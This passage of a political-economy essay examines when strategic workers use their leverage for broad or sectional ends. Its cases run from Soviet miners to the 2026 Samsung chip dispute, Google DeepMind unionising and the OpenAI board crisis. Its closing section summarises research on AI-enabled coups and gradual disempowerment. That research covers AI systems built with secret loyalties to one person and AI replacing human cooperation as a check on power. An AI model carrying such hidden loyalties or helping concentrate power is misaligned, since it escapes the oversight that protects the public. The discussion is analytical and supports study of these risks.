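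According to Stephen Crowley, an American political scientist who interviewed miners and steelworkers, the strikers occupied city squares and elected strike committees, and their demands soon ranged from consumer goods to deeper political and economic reform. The purpose of the strike was unclear even at the time. In *Perestroika from Below*, Friedgut and Siegelbaum (1990) complain that neither Soviet nor Western reporters had explained why the miners struck, or against whom.

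Mikhail Gorbachev's government quickly settled by promising goods, better pay and more independence for the mines, and the miners went back to work. By Olson's reasoning, the miners gained from this deal because the 400,000 strikers were less than 0.4 per cent of a workforce of well over 100 million, so people elsewhere would bear nearly all the loss from sending scarce goods to the coalfields.

But the government failed to keep many of its promises. That autumn some Vorkuta miners struck again and demanded an end to the Communist Party's constitutional monopoly on power. On the first anniversary of the 1989 strike, miners in several coalfields stopped work for a day to call for the Soviet government's resignation. They later founded an independent union. In March 1991 around 300,000 miners began a strike that lasted about two months, and many of them demanded that Gorbachev resign. The strike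 ended after Boris Yeltsin, leader of the Russian republic within the Soviet Union, arranged to take over the Russian mines, and the Soviet Union dissolved later that year.

Chen and Sil, who compare labour in post-communist countries, name the miners and Solidarity as the clearest examples of workers helping to weaken communist rule. But the miners were one pressure among many in 1991, alongside nationalist movements, empty shops and Yeltsin's ambitions.

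The change in their demands supports Luxemburg's view more than Lenin's. No party called the 1989 strike, and its leaders were largely unknown outside their own mines. The miners learned from a broken settlement that their quarrel was with the government as well as their managers. Outside politicians mattered by 1991, when Yeltsin and his allies were courting the strike committees. Ideas therefore reached the miners from outside, as Lenin had said they must, but these were about markets and private ownership. After 1991 the miners' demands returned to their own livelihoods, and in May 1998 unpaid miners blocked the Trans-Siberian Railway.

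Bellin's theory seems to fail here. It implies that Soviet miners should have been loyal, since they were among the country's best-paid industrial workers and the state heavily subsidised their mines. Yet Crowley stresses in *Hot Coal, Cold Steel* (1997) that they backed the end of communism even though capitalism threatened those subsidies, and that they later sought protection from the market. The theory might still hold if it is applied to the miners' organisations rather than their industry. The mines depended on state money, but the strike committees had grown up outside the official unions and owed the state nothing.

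Many miners also believed that the state was buying their coal too cheaply and that they would earn more if the mines could sell it themselves. On that view, a demand that looks like a sacrifice was a mistaken attempt to earn more. This is a serious problem for any theory based on material interests, because its predictions depend on what workers believed, and researchers often infer those beliefs from the demands the theory was supposed to explain.

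### Why the steelworkers stayed at work

The miners' neighbours in the steelworks did not join them. Crowley's *Barriers to Collective Action* (1994) compares the two groups in the same communities. This is a "most similar" comparison, between cases alike in as many ways as possible except for the outcome. The miners and steelworkers lived under the same government and local officials and shopped in the same half-empty stores.

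In the Soviet coalfields, steelworkers lived in the same places as the miners but stayed at work. This is evidence against a well-known explanation of why miners strike. Clark Kerr and Abraham Siegel argued in 1954 that strikes are most common where workers live apart from the rest of society, as in many mining towns and ports.

Crowley attributes the difference to "mutual dependence". Soviet plants were short of labour and needed to keep their workers, who depended on them for things they could not easily buy, such as flats, food, holidays and nursery places. Large steelworks could provide far more of these than most mines. A steelworker with a grievance therefore had good reason to avoid antagonising his managers and the official union, which handled many of the benefits. If he had waited eight years for a flat, he might lose his place in the queue by striking.

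Pay is less effective than a flat or a car at securing loyalty, because everyone in a grade gets the same rise and can spend it anywhere. A flat or a car is given to one person at somebody's discretion, and that person may lose it by leaving or making trouble. The housing allowances that Iran's oil company granted in 1978 were closer to pay, which may be one reason they won so little loyalty.

Differences in the work itself weaken the comparison between miners and steelworkers. Miners worked in small crews, in great danger, and could stop work at a coalface without wrecking it. A blast furnace or coke oven may suffer lasting damage if it cools, so steelworkers had a practical reason for caution, as the operators at the Abadan refinery did. Mines also provided housing and nurseries, so the two groups differed only in how much they depended on their employers. Crowley's explanation also fits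 the 1990s poorly, because the steelworkers' unions stayed weak even as the economy collapsed and many plants had less to give. He can answer that workers depend more on a failing plant when they have no alternative, but if dependence keeps people quiet whether benefits are good or bad, it is hard to say what would prove him wrong.

Mutual dependence also explains only whether workers strike, not what they demand. The steelworkers asked for neither soap nor Gorbachev's resignation, so nobody knows which they would have demanded.

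### What large datasets can and cannot settle

Case studies like these don't establish whether the same thing happens elsewhere. Two studies of protest campaigns against governments each cover many countries.

Butcher, Gray and Mitchell (2018), in *Striking It Free?*, statistically compared the outcomes of civil resistance campaigns that national trade unions joined with those of campaigns they did not. Such campaigns seek to change or remove a government mainly without violence. As in the argument about strategic position, they expected unions to bring leverage wherever the state partly depends on their members. They also expected local branches and a national structure to keep a campaign alive under pressure. Campaigns with national unions were more likely to win major concessions in the short term, less likely to fail, and more likely to lead to democracy afterwards. The size of the campaign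 helped only with short-term success, so a large campaign without a union seems less likely to lead to democracy than its size might suggest.

For *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) collected data on opposition movements around the world from 1900 to 2006 and recorded which social group dominated each one, such as industrial workers, the urban middle classes or peasants. They compared what followed each movement with the results of other movements and with periods when a country had no organised mass opposition. Their plain-language summary, *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries*, reports that movements dominated by industrial workers were better at bringing democracy than every other kind. That result held after they accounted for other explanations, while the evidence for middle-class movements was mixed. The link with democracy was stronger in urban societies and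 in recent decades.

The main difficulty with both studies is that unions and workers may join campaigns that are already likely to win. An invented example shows how far this could mislead. Of 100 campaigns, 50 are strong, with a 70 per cent chance of success, and 50 are weak, with a 20 per cent chance. Unions join 40 of the strong campaigns and 10 of the weak ones, but do not change any campaign's chance of success.

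| | Strong campaigns | Weak campaigns | Expected successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With unions | 40 | 10 | 28 + 2 = 30 | 60% |
| Without unions | 10 | 40 | 7 + 8 = 15 | 30% |

If unions tend to join campaigns that are already likely to win, they would seem to double the chance of success without having any effect. Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing campaigns that were alike in other respects. *Who Revolt?*, another version of the second study with data up to 2012, also tests whether the results could arise because campaigns begin in countries already moving toward democracy. The finding about industrial workers held up in this test. But such tests can't account for things nobody has measured, such as a union leader's private sense that a dictator is about to fall.

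In an earlier study, *Intellectuals and Democratization, 1905–1912 and 1989–1996*, Kurzman and Leahey (2004) found that countries where more adults had higher education made larger gains in democracy between 1989 and 1996. This may not conflict with the findings on workers, because it concerns a country's population rather than who took part in its movements. Educated people may have advised or joined movements made up mostly of workers, as they did in Poland.

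Neither of the newer studies shows what small strategic groups do with their leverage. The data leave out strikes over pay that never challenged the government, such as those by the air traffic controllers in 1981 and the East Coast dockers in 2024. This excludes most cases in which strategic workers acted for themselves. The categories are also too coarse. Textile workers and refinery workers both count as industrial workers, and a control room with 400 operators is counted only as part of a national union. In a mass revolution such as Iran's, the group that dominated the street protests may not be the one that cut off the government's revenue.

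Both studies also measure what movements achieved rather than what they demanded. *Mass Mobilization in the Modern Era* (Dahl, Dahlum and colleagues, 2025) has since extended the record of opposition movements back to 1789 and forward to 2019, and it covers their social make-up and ideology. That should allow better tests of who brings about democracy. But testing how strategic workers use their leverage would require a list of all their strikes, including routine ones, with the workers' demands and the offers they refused.

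The large studies do agree with the case studies about allies. *Pillars of protest*, a research summary for the Norwegian aid agency Norad, finds that mass movements do better when they cut across social divisions and build on existing organisations, although their success rate has started to fall. One reason, according to *Joining forces* (Dahlum 2023), may be that a coalition of different groups has more ways to put pressure on a government. *Preconditions for pacted transitions from authoritarian rule* adds that negotiated transitions tend to succeed if unions take part in the talks, or if the regime already tolerates some pluralism.

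### Fifteen cases against six conditions

The table compares the cases by six conditions that these theories and histories suggest. "Movement" means a wider campaign or protest movement was already under way. "Blocked" means the workers could not bargain and strike freely over their own terms. "Ties" are working links with other groups of workers or campaigners. "Dependence" covers housing, scarce goods, privileges or a job that only one employer offers. "Binding" means members could instruct, watch or remove their leaders. "Hard to replace" means nobody else could soon do the work. A question mark means the evidence is too thin to judge. Many entries are matters of opinion, and another reader might change several.

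| Workers | Demand | Movement | Blocked | Ties | Dependence | Binding | Hard to replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iranian oil workers, 1978 | Broad, with pay claims | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Gdańsk shipyard workers, 1980 | Broad | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| American air traffic controllers, 1981 | Sectional | No | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Partly |
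| San Francisco dockers, 1984 | Broad | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| East Coast dockers, 2024 | Sectional | No | No | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
| Durban dockers, 1972 | Sectional | No | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Durban dockers, 2008 | Broad | Yes | No | Yes | ? | ? | Partly |
| Northern Irish power workers, 1974 | Broad | Yes | No | Partly | ? | No | Yes |
| Northern Irish power workers, 1977 | Refused a broad strike | Partly | No | Partly | ? | Yes | Yes |
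| Chilean truck owners, 1972 | Sectional at first | Yes | No | Partly | No | ? | Partly |
| El Teniente copper miners, 1973 | Sectional | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | ? | Partly |
| Chilean copper workers, 1983 | Broad | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | ? | No |
| Venezuelan oil staff, 2002–03 | Broad | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | ? | Partly |
| Soviet miners, 1989–91 | Sectional, then broad | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes |
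| Soviet steelworkers, 1989–91 | No strike | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |

Ties to other people fit the cases best. All eight groups that pressed broad demands had at least some ties, and the groups with the strongest ties all pressed broad demands. The pattern is partly circular, because striking for other people is itself a tie to them, but in San Francisco and Gdańsk, at least, the ties existed before the strike. The Soviet miners fit least well, since their ties were mostly to other miners and even the neighboring steelworkers did not join the strike.

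A wider movement was under way in seven of the eight cases in which workers pressed broad demands. In the eighth, Chile in 1983, the copper workers' call started the protests. A movement gives strategic workers a cause to join, but they do not always join it. The El Teniente miners struck over their pay in the middle of a national political crisis, and the Soviet steelworkers did nothing while much of the country was arguing about reform.

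Blocked bargaining explains only some political strikes. It helps to explain how pay claims became political in Iran, Poland and the Soviet Union, where strikers could not protect their gains under the existing government. But the San Francisco dockers, the Durban dockers of 2008 and the Northern Irish power workers all had legal unions and struck for political ends without first having a pay dispute. *Union Density and Political Strikes* (Lindvall 2013) finds that political strikes in rich democracies are most common when unions are neither very weak nor very strong. Weak unions can't threaten much, and governments tend to settle with strong ones before a strike begins.

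The table shows no clear link between workers' dependence and how broad their demands were, and almost all the evidence for such a link comes from the miners and steelworkers. The Venezuelan oil staff depended heavily on the state company but defied it. The truck owners and the East Coast dockers did not depend on anyone's favours, yet they pressed sectional demands.

Organisations that bind their leaders seem to make a group better at doing what its members want, whatever that is. Members' votes committed San Francisco's dockers to a boycott in support of South Africans, kept the controllers fighting for their pay, and kept Ballylumford running in 1977. This supports Cole's criticism that Ahlquist and Levi's focus on rules gives too little weight to members' politics.

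Being hard to replace is a poor predictor of what workers will demand, but it matters more for whether they win. Of the seven groups in the table that were clearly hard to replace, four pressed broad demands, one pressed a sectional demand and two stayed at work.

Six yes-or-no conditions can combine in 64 ways, and fifteen mostly well-known cases can cover only a few of them. The people who filled in the table also already knew how each case ended. Comparisons between the same kinds of workers at different times are more trustworthy, because their place in production hardly changed. Chile's copper workers turned from pay to democracy after losing earnings and many of their rights. Durban's dockers made wage demands when they had no legal union, and refused to handle a cargo of weapons when they had one. Hardship broadened the demands in Chile and security broadened them in Durban, so a theory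 that relies on only one of these conditions will fail to explain the other case.

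## How have workers in the AI industry used their leverage so far?

Late on 20 May 2026, an hour before an 18-day strike was due to begin, Samsung Electronics and its South Korean unions agreed on a new bonus system. More than 48,000 employees had been ready to strike, most of whom made memory chips, which were already scarce and which AI data centres need in huge numbers. This is the clearest case so far of workers threatening to cut off something AI developers depend on, and they did it for a larger share of Samsung's profits. AI developers' own employees have more often made demands on behalf of other people, but they have seldom withheld work to win them.

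### A rival's bonuses

The world's three main makers of memory chips are Samsung and SK Hynix, both South Korean, and the American firm Micron. In September 2025 SK Hynix agreed with its union to remove a cap on bonuses and to set aside 10 per cent of its annual operating profit for them. Samsung still capped bonuses at half of annual pay. In the Samsung union's comparison, reported in CNA's *Samsung workers protest over huge pay gap with SK Hynix*, a chip worker with a basic salary of 76 million won (about $51,000) would get a bonus of 38 million won for 2025, less than a third of what SK Hynix would pay someone on similar wages.

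Liu and Seo, in *AI turned Samsung into a $1 trillion company*, put the average SK Hynix bonus at 700 million won, about 18 times the average at Samsung. The union would probably have cited a gap that large if it already existed, so the number is more likely a forecast for a later, more profitable year.

Samsung's workers could see what SK Hynix's workers had won. Many left for SK Hynix, and others joined a union. Samsung had long fought unions and had its first walkout only in 2024. By April 2026 its unions had more than 90,000 members, over 70 per cent of its South Korean workforce. They asked Samsung to abolish the cap on bonuses, put 15 per cent of operating profit into bonuses, make both changes permanent and raise basic pay by 7 per cent. Management offered 10 per cent of operating profit, with extra money for memory staff that year, but refused to lift the cap.

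The workers made these demands for their own gain and were frank about it. One man who handled logistics for a chip assembly line told reporters that "more than 90 per cent of employees work for pay". The largest union also argued, probably correctly, that Samsung would lose engineers to competitors if it paid less, but that argument was about Samsung's interests rather than a broader cause.

### What a strike would have stopped

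On 23 April tens of thousands of workers, 40,000 by the union's count, held a one-day rally at Samsung's complex in Pyeongtaek, south of Seoul. According to union figures reported in 세계일보's *삼성 노조 “결의대회 하루 만에 파운드리 생산 58% 급감”*, production on that night's shift fell by 58.1 per cent in the foundry business, which makes chips to other companies' designs, and by 18.4 per cent in memory. Foundry lines handle many different products, so they are less automated and need more skilled workers.

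The figures come from one side of the dispute and cover eight hours, so they are a poor guide to an 18-day strike. But they suggest that automation had already weakened the memory workers' leverage, even though these workers made the chips AI companies most wanted.

The union also planned for the staff who run safety systems, such as those that prevent chemical leaks, to join the strike. On 18 May a court ordered that normal numbers of these workers stay on duty. The refinery operators at Abadan had hesitated to use leverage that could wreck their plant, but at Samsung a judge made the decision for the workers.

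About six days before the strike was due to start, Samsung began feeding fewer wafers, the silicon discs on which chips are made, into its lines and put some equipment on standby. By then more than 43,000 people had signed up to strike, over half of the chip division. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung starts winding down chip production six days before planned 18-day strike* collects several estimates of the damage. Kwon Seok-joon, a professor at Sungkyunkwan University, expected direct losses of 10 trillion to 17 trillion won. The bank JPMorgan thought the total could reach 43 trillion won ($28 billion), including labour costs and the time needed to restart production. The union claimed more than 30 trillion won.

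The market research firm TrendForce expected a much smaller effect on everyone else. It thought the strike could disrupt 3 to 4 per cent of the world's supply of DRAM, the main type of working memory, and 2 to 3 per cent of NAND, which is used for storage. Both estimates could be right, because SK Hynix and Micron would have gained much of what Samsung lost. But with memory already short, even a 3 per cent loss could have pushed prices up further for AI companies and other computer buyers. The strikers could therefore have hurt their employer badly and slowed the building of data centres somewhat, but they could not have stopped it.

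### What the threat won

Samsung agreed to put 10.5 per cent of the chip division's operating profit into a special bonus pool with no cap. Analysts expected an operating profit of about 300 trillion won ($200 billion) in 2026, nearly all of it from chips. On that forecast, management's April offer was worth about 30 trillion won, the deal 31.5 trillion and the union's demand 45 trillion. The last month of strike threats therefore gained workers only about 1.5 trillion won a year, a tenth of the gap between the two sides.

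The workers won more than that suggests. Management had refused to remove the cap and promised extra money for only one year, but the new system runs for ten. Fear of a strike may also have contributed to the 10 per cent offer. Basic pay rose by 6.2 per cent on average.

The terms also tie the workers' pay to the AI boom. The Korea Herald's *Two-thirds of Samsung union members cast ballots on 1st day* reports that Samsung will pay the special bonuses in its own shares if the chip division makes more than 200 trillion won a year until 2028 and 100 trillion won a year from 2029 to 2035. Chip workers now have a personal interest in high memory prices and uninterrupted production.

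Samsung's union members ratified the wage deal on 27 May. The Korea Herald's *Samsung's strike-averting wage deal passes union vote* reports that 73.7 per cent of the 62,616 voters approved it, on a turnout of 95.5 per cent. The labour minister had mediated the final talks himself, according to The Straits Times' *Samsung’s unionised workers in South Korea approve pay deal*. Samsung's revenue equals more than 12 per cent of South Korea's GDP, and the prime minister had warned that a strike would leave "deep scars across the national economy".

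### The employees the deal left out

Employees in Samsung's consumer division, which makes phones, televisions and household appliances, got shares worth about 6 million won each, while memory workers could expect up to 600 million won. The unions had bargained for both groups but then accepted what amounted to a separate settlement for one of them. On 26 May, while voting was under way, a smaller union of consumer-division staff said it had asked a court to block the vote, but voting finished the next day as planned.

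*Samsung's semiconductor-consumer divide deepens from pay dispute to labor talks* (Lee, 2026) describes a reasonable complaint from workers in Samsung's consumer division. When memory prices rise, the chip division earns more, but the consumer division pays more for the chips in its phones. The consumer division had also helped support the chip business through its years of losses. Samsung replied that bonuses should depend on results. In the first half of 2026, the chip division made 142.9 trillion won and the consumer division made 2.1 trillion.

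About 18,000 members left Samsung's largest union, and on 4 June it lost its status as the union of most Samsung employees, according to Tech Times' *Samsung First-Ever Majority Union Collapses* (2026). Fan (2026) also reports the loss of majority status in *Samsung's biggest union loses majority status after bonus talks*. The numbers are plausible, because the union had 70,850 members when voting on the deal began. Losing 18,000 would leave about 53,000, which is less than half of Samsung's South Korean workforce (a little over 60,000).

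The chip workers were numerous enough inside the union to approve a deal that served them, and the others could only leave, whereas Olson would have expected an organisation that covered most of the company to look after all of it. *삼성 초기업노조 "DS·DX 투트랙 교섭 체계로"…최승호 위원장 재신임 묻는다* (김, 2026) reports that the day after the vote, the union's leader, Choi Seung-ho, proposed separate bargaining for the two divisions and offered to face a vote of confidence. His own members did not punish him, and in September he won 94 per cent of the vote for a seat on Samsung's works council. His union took all five of the chip-division seats it contested, according to *최승호 초기업노조 위원장 등 삼성전자 DS부문 후보 5명 전원 당선* (권, 2026).

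The consumer staff have kept protesting. They demanded 1,000 Samsung shares each, which would cost more than 12 trillion won in total, and in September some began a sit-in near the chairman's home. Their union also elected new leaders who want to bargain jointly with the chip workers, according to NewsTomato's *삼성전자 DX노조, 새 위원장 선출…DS와 공동교섭 추진* (2026). The largest union has refused to bargain jointly in the 2027 talks. On 5 November, consumer staff rallied again at Samsung's Suwon campus and asked for an apology, cash compensation and a single agreement for both divisions. Their division had just made a quarterly loss of 800 billion won, its second loss in a row, according to Webtekno's *Samsung’da Prim Gerginliği*.

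Samsung's workforce has meanwhile split further. A group of employees applied to form a sixth union on 4 November. According to The Korea Herald's *Samsung Electronics faces push for sixth labor union amid alleged internal rifts* (2026), the largest union said past and present leaders of the consumer division's union were behind the application. An unnamed labour official thought a quarrel among those leaders might have prompted it, but their union denied this. An application for a seventh union followed nine days later. The seventh union's leader was one of two officials the largest union had expelled while reorganising itself around chip staff, according to 류 (2026), *삼성전자, 이달에만 제6·제7노조 연이어 설립 추진*.

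The ability to disrupt production does not fully explain who gained. By the union's figures, the April rally disrupted foundry lines about three times as much as memory lines, but the foundry business was losing money, so its workers had less to share out than those in the profitable part of the company. The deal postponed for a year the question of how loss-making units would share in the bonuses. Lee (2026) reports in *Samsung Union Courts Non-Memory Staff to Regain Majority Amid Pushback* that by September the largest union was trying to win over foundry and other non-memory staff to regain its majority.

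### The same claim elsewhere

The demand for a fixed share of profit has spread to a Samsung company outside the AI industry. At Samsung Biologics, which makes drugs for other firms, the union asked for 15 per cent of operating profit and a 9.5 per cent pay rise. After more than six months it still had no agreement. About 400 of the union's roughly 4,000 members began a partial strike on 6 November, while a court order kept key production running (Nam, 2026, *Samsung Biologics labor dispute drags on as union stages another strike*). The comparison suggests that the memory shortage helped the chip workers a good deal, though the two companies differ in other ways too.

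SK Hynix's production workers settled again in September 2026 without a strike. After rejecting a 60–40 split, they accepted bonuses paid half in cash and half in shares, with 57.08 per cent voting in favour, according to Nam (2026) in *SK hynix unions agree to receive half of bonuses in cash*. In October, the union at Micron in Taiwan, the third of the big memory makers, called a one-day strike for firm terms on the 2026 bonus and clearer profit-sharing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron's Taiwan union will launch a one-day strike this week*.

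None of the main demands in these disputes concerned people outside the companies. Jo Geun-jun, who heads a South Korean labour research and advocacy group, saw the bonuses as part of an "extreme form of hyper-polarization" between permanent staff at big firms and a growing number of workers without job security. This describes the result fairly, but the chip workers did not create the divide, and money saved by shrinking the bonus pool would have gone to shareholders before it reached any temporary worker.

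Workers outside the AI industry can also delay it. In June 2026, South Korean ready-mixed concrete drivers went on strike and disrupted the construction of Samsung and SK Hynix chip plants (Chen 2026, *South Korea concrete strike clouds chip supply*). Their concrete, like that of the American drivers at Glacier Northwest, has to be poured soon after it is mixed.

### Google and Project Maven

Technology staff first showed in 2018 that they could change a company's AI policy. Google had a contract with the US Department of Defense, known as Project Maven, to analyse drone footage with AI. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to cancel the contract and promise never to build technology for war. About a dozen resigned, and nine engineers refused to build a security feature that Google needed for other sensitive military work.

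The demand served a broad cause, because the people most likely to benefit lived where the drones flew. Most of those who took part only signed their names, and they risked little by doing so at a time when other employers were eager to hire them. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it ended the following year. It also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that broke international norms.

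The protest changed what Google did, but the project continued with other contractors. Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech* says the US military has reportedly used Maven to choose targets in the Iran war. Dockworkers who refuse a cargo face the same problem if the next port will unload it. Google also removed the promise from its website in February 2025.

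### The threat to leave OpenAI

The most effective use of leverage by AI laboratory staff so far was a mass threat to resign. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave and follow Altman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and then resigned. Altman returned on 22 November, and all but one of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

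The threat to leave worked because it was believable and OpenAI's employees risked little by carrying it out. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had publicly offered to hire anyone who left and to match their pay. The air traffic controllers in 1981 had no such second employer. OpenAI's board could not replace 90 per cent of the people who built and ran the company's models.

It is harder to tell whom the demand was meant to benefit. The signatories wrote that the board had endangered the company's mission of making sure that advanced AI benefits all of humanity. But they also had a lot of money at stake, because investors had been about to buy employees' shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, roughly three times its value at the start of the year. The crisis put that sale in doubt, but it went ahead after Altman came back.

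The letter cannot show whether the employees acted out of loyalty, conviction or self-interest, because we don't know whether they would have signed if their shares had been safe whoever won. Some probably also signed because nearly everyone around them had. Their financial stake does not prove that they were insincere, but it makes their action poor evidence that laboratory staff will make sacrifices for the public.

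The result of the OpenAI employees' action matters more than their motive, because they used their leverage to defeat the one body that could overrule the company's management on the public's behalf. The board belonged to a non-profit and had a duty to put the mission ahead of investors. The result matters even though the directors may well have handled Altman's dismissal badly. A law firm's review, completed in March 2024, found that they had acted because their trust in him had broken down, and not out of concern over safety or the pace of development.

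### Letters and resignations in 2026

In April 2026 Google agreed to let the Department of Defense use its AI models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". The deal reportedly rules out mass surveillance within the United States and autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* reports that Google has no right to veto how the government uses the models.

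More than 600 employees signed a letter against the deal, but Google kept the deal and said it was proud to support national security. Truthout's *Google AI Workers in UK Launch Union Campaign* concludes that the leverage that worked in 2018 had lost its effect.

Two more specific explanations are that a smaller share of employees signed and that refusing had become riskier for the company. In 2018 about 4,000 of some 85,000 employees signed, or nearly 5 per cent. In 2026 the 600 came from a workforce of roughly 190,000, or about 0.3 per cent. Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise* reports that OpenAI, xAI, Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon had all accepted similar terms. When the AI developer Anthropic refused, the Pentagon ordered the armed forces and their contractors to stop using its products. The 2026 letter threatened no loss of labour, so it was unlikely to outweigh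 the risk of similar treatment.

A larger letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, followed in July, with signatures from more than 1,100 people employed in the industry when it appeared. It was about how fast companies develop their most advanced models. If such a letter persuaded companies to slow down, most of the benefit would go to people outside them, while signatories who own shares could lose money. That makes it better evidence of concern for others than the OpenAI letter, where the staff's demand matched their financial interest. But signing a letter withholds no labour, so it does not test how much the signatories would give up.

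Some workers have given up their jobs in protest. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, resigned in October over the company's military contracts, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026). She objected that the contracts did not require enough human control over automated decisions to kill. *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) quotes a BBC report that others had also recently resigned.

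Liguori also published her employment contract, which barred her from criticising DeepMind for the rest of her life. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), an article sympathetic to the staff, reports that the company is now considering changing that clause in existing contracts. So far her resignation seems to have done more for her former colleagues' freedom to speak than for the people she was worried about, since the military contracts remain in place. By resigning, she also lost any say inside the company, where she had been part of the effort to form a union.

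### A union at Google DeepMind

That effort began publicly on 5 May 2026, when staff in London asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite. In a vote of CWU members at DeepMind, 98 per cent were in favour. People who had already joined a union were likely to want one recognised, so the result is weak evidence of what the rest of the staff wanted. Google pointed out that there had been no vote of the workforce.

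The union's demands would mostly benefit people who do not work at Google.

| Demand | Who would gain | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the US Department of Defense and the Israeli military from using Google's AI | People whom those forces might harm | Broad; an outcome |
| Restore the promise not to build AI for weapons or surveillance | People who might become targets of either | Broad; an outcome |
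| Set up an independent ethics body | Anyone affected by Google's AI | Broad; a procedure |
| Let employees refuse projects on moral grounds | Staff who object; other people, if enough staff refuse | Unclear |

The first two demands are broad but not necessarily popular. Many Americans and Israelis would say that their armed forces protect them and should have the best technology available, and a thousand engineers in London have no mandate to decide otherwise. An ethics body would allow more consideration of that argument, although much would depend on who appointed its members.

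In May, DeepMind staff were considering "research strikes", in which they would keep working but do nothing likely to improve core products such as Google's AI assistant, Gemini. Pressure on Google would build much more slowly than in a walkout by controllers or power workers, because the existing models would keep running. Such a strike could still harm a company racing its competitors. Staff told Steinhorn that managers worry a great deal about losing researchers and have avoided layoffs for years. Liguori believes AI companies "cannot afford strikes", but said one was not close.

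Strikers would have reason to fear dismissal. In April 2024 Google dismissed about 50 employees after sit-ins at its American offices against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion cloud computing contract with the Israeli government. But DeepMind's researchers are harder to replace than most of those employees, and organising through a recognised union would give them more legal protection than an unofficial protest.

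Talks with Google went badly. John Chadfield, the CWU's officer for technology workers, complained that managers had left the matter to the personnel department. Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to employees on both sides. Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026) reports that on 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the British government body that can order a vote on union recognition. The application covers about 1,000 people in product-focused jobs, though Steinhorn puts the number at 1,200. On 1 December the organisers expected a vote soon and hoped that more than half of the staff would take part.

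Winning union recognition would not oblige Google to discuss its military contracts. The company argues that the union could bargain only over matters such as hours and holiday pay, and this is largely correct under British law. Employers who are forced to recognise a union must negotiate over pay, hours and holidays, but can refuse to discuss anything else. DeepMind's staff may therefore be unable to bargain over the cause that led them to organise, much as the American air traffic controllers' union of the 1970s could not bargain over pay, which its members cared about most.

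## Can the public rely on small groups of AI-era workers?

Every strike in this comparison put pressure on an employer or a government that needed the strikers' cooperation. If AI learns to do most jobs, fewer people will be able to apply that pressure by refusing to work. This power may then shift to the workers whom AI developers and their suppliers still need, and everyone else would have to hope that they use it well.

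### Cooperation as a check on power

Three works from 2025 treat the need for human cooperation as a limit on the powerful, but they make different claims about losing that limit. *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, is about deliberate seizures of power. Anyone who wanted to take over a state has so far needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, but the paper argues that a leader with capable enough AI could do without them. A head of government or of an AI company might deploy systems that obey one person, build a secret loyalty into systems that others then use, or keep the most powerful capabilities for a small group.

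*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) makes a broader claim that doesn't depend on anyone plotting to seize power. The paper argues that people keep institutions roughly in line with their wishes both openly, by voting, boycotting and striking, and without trying, because economies and states depend on their work. AI would weaken both kinds of influence. Unions lose leverage when an employer can use machines instead. A government also has to avoid antagonising its police and soldiers, who can overthrow it, stand aside while others do, or refuse particular orders. It would have less to fear from automated forces.

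*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) argues that states and companies are motivated to look after people who bring in money or could remove them from power. States that live on oil need most of their citizens less, and many neglect them. Taxes on companies supplied 11.5 per cent of the average rich country's revenue in 2022, while oil supplies about 30 per cent in Norway and 75 per cent in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine expect governments to come to depend on AI companies as these states depend on oil. Threats of revolt have pushed some oil monarchies, such as Oman, to build welfare states, but Drago and Laine doubt such threats would work against a state with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones.

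Iran in 1978 was an oil state too. Oil income made the Shah less dependent on most Iranians' taxes, but more dependent on a few tens of thousands of oil workers. AI could similarly concentrate leverage in a small group of workers for as long as it needs human staff. Kulveit and colleagues think much of the power could pass to AI systems, in which case these workers would hold it only temporarily.

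All of this depends on how far AI advances. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios such as Kulveit's and points out that they all assume uninterrupted technical progress. If progress stalls, many more people will still be needed. But human cooperation has never been a dependable check. Soldiers fired on crowds in Tehran and Gdańsk, and the power workers at Ballylumford used their refusal to bring down a government that most of them disliked but an elected assembly supported.

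### The last people needed

Drago and Laine expect companies to replace office staff from the bottom up, first hiring fewer beginners, then laying off junior staff, then managers, until only the top executives remain. In the last stage, which they call their most speculative, some boards replace the executives too. They add that regulation, union pressure or cautious investors could slow this, and that companies may replace some jobs, such as software engineering, sooner than others of the same rank.

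If they are right about the order, a company's leaders would be the last people in it who could refuse an instruction, which is a serious problem for anyone who hopes that staff will restrain them.

A smaller group is also less likely to include someone who refuses an order. Suppose an order needs all 200 people in a group to comply, and each has a 2 per cent chance of refusing, independently of the others. The chance that nobody refuses is 0.98²⁰⁰, or less than 2 per cent. With ten people, it is 0.98¹⁰, or about 82 per cent. If the leader can also choose ten people who each have only a 0.5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that nobody refuses rises to 95 per cent.

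Real colleagues influence one another, so refusals would come in clusters. Ten people can also agree on what to do more easily than 200, and each would have more leverage. But the calculation applies to leaks as well as refusals. The fewer people who know about a plan, the less likely one of them is to reveal it.

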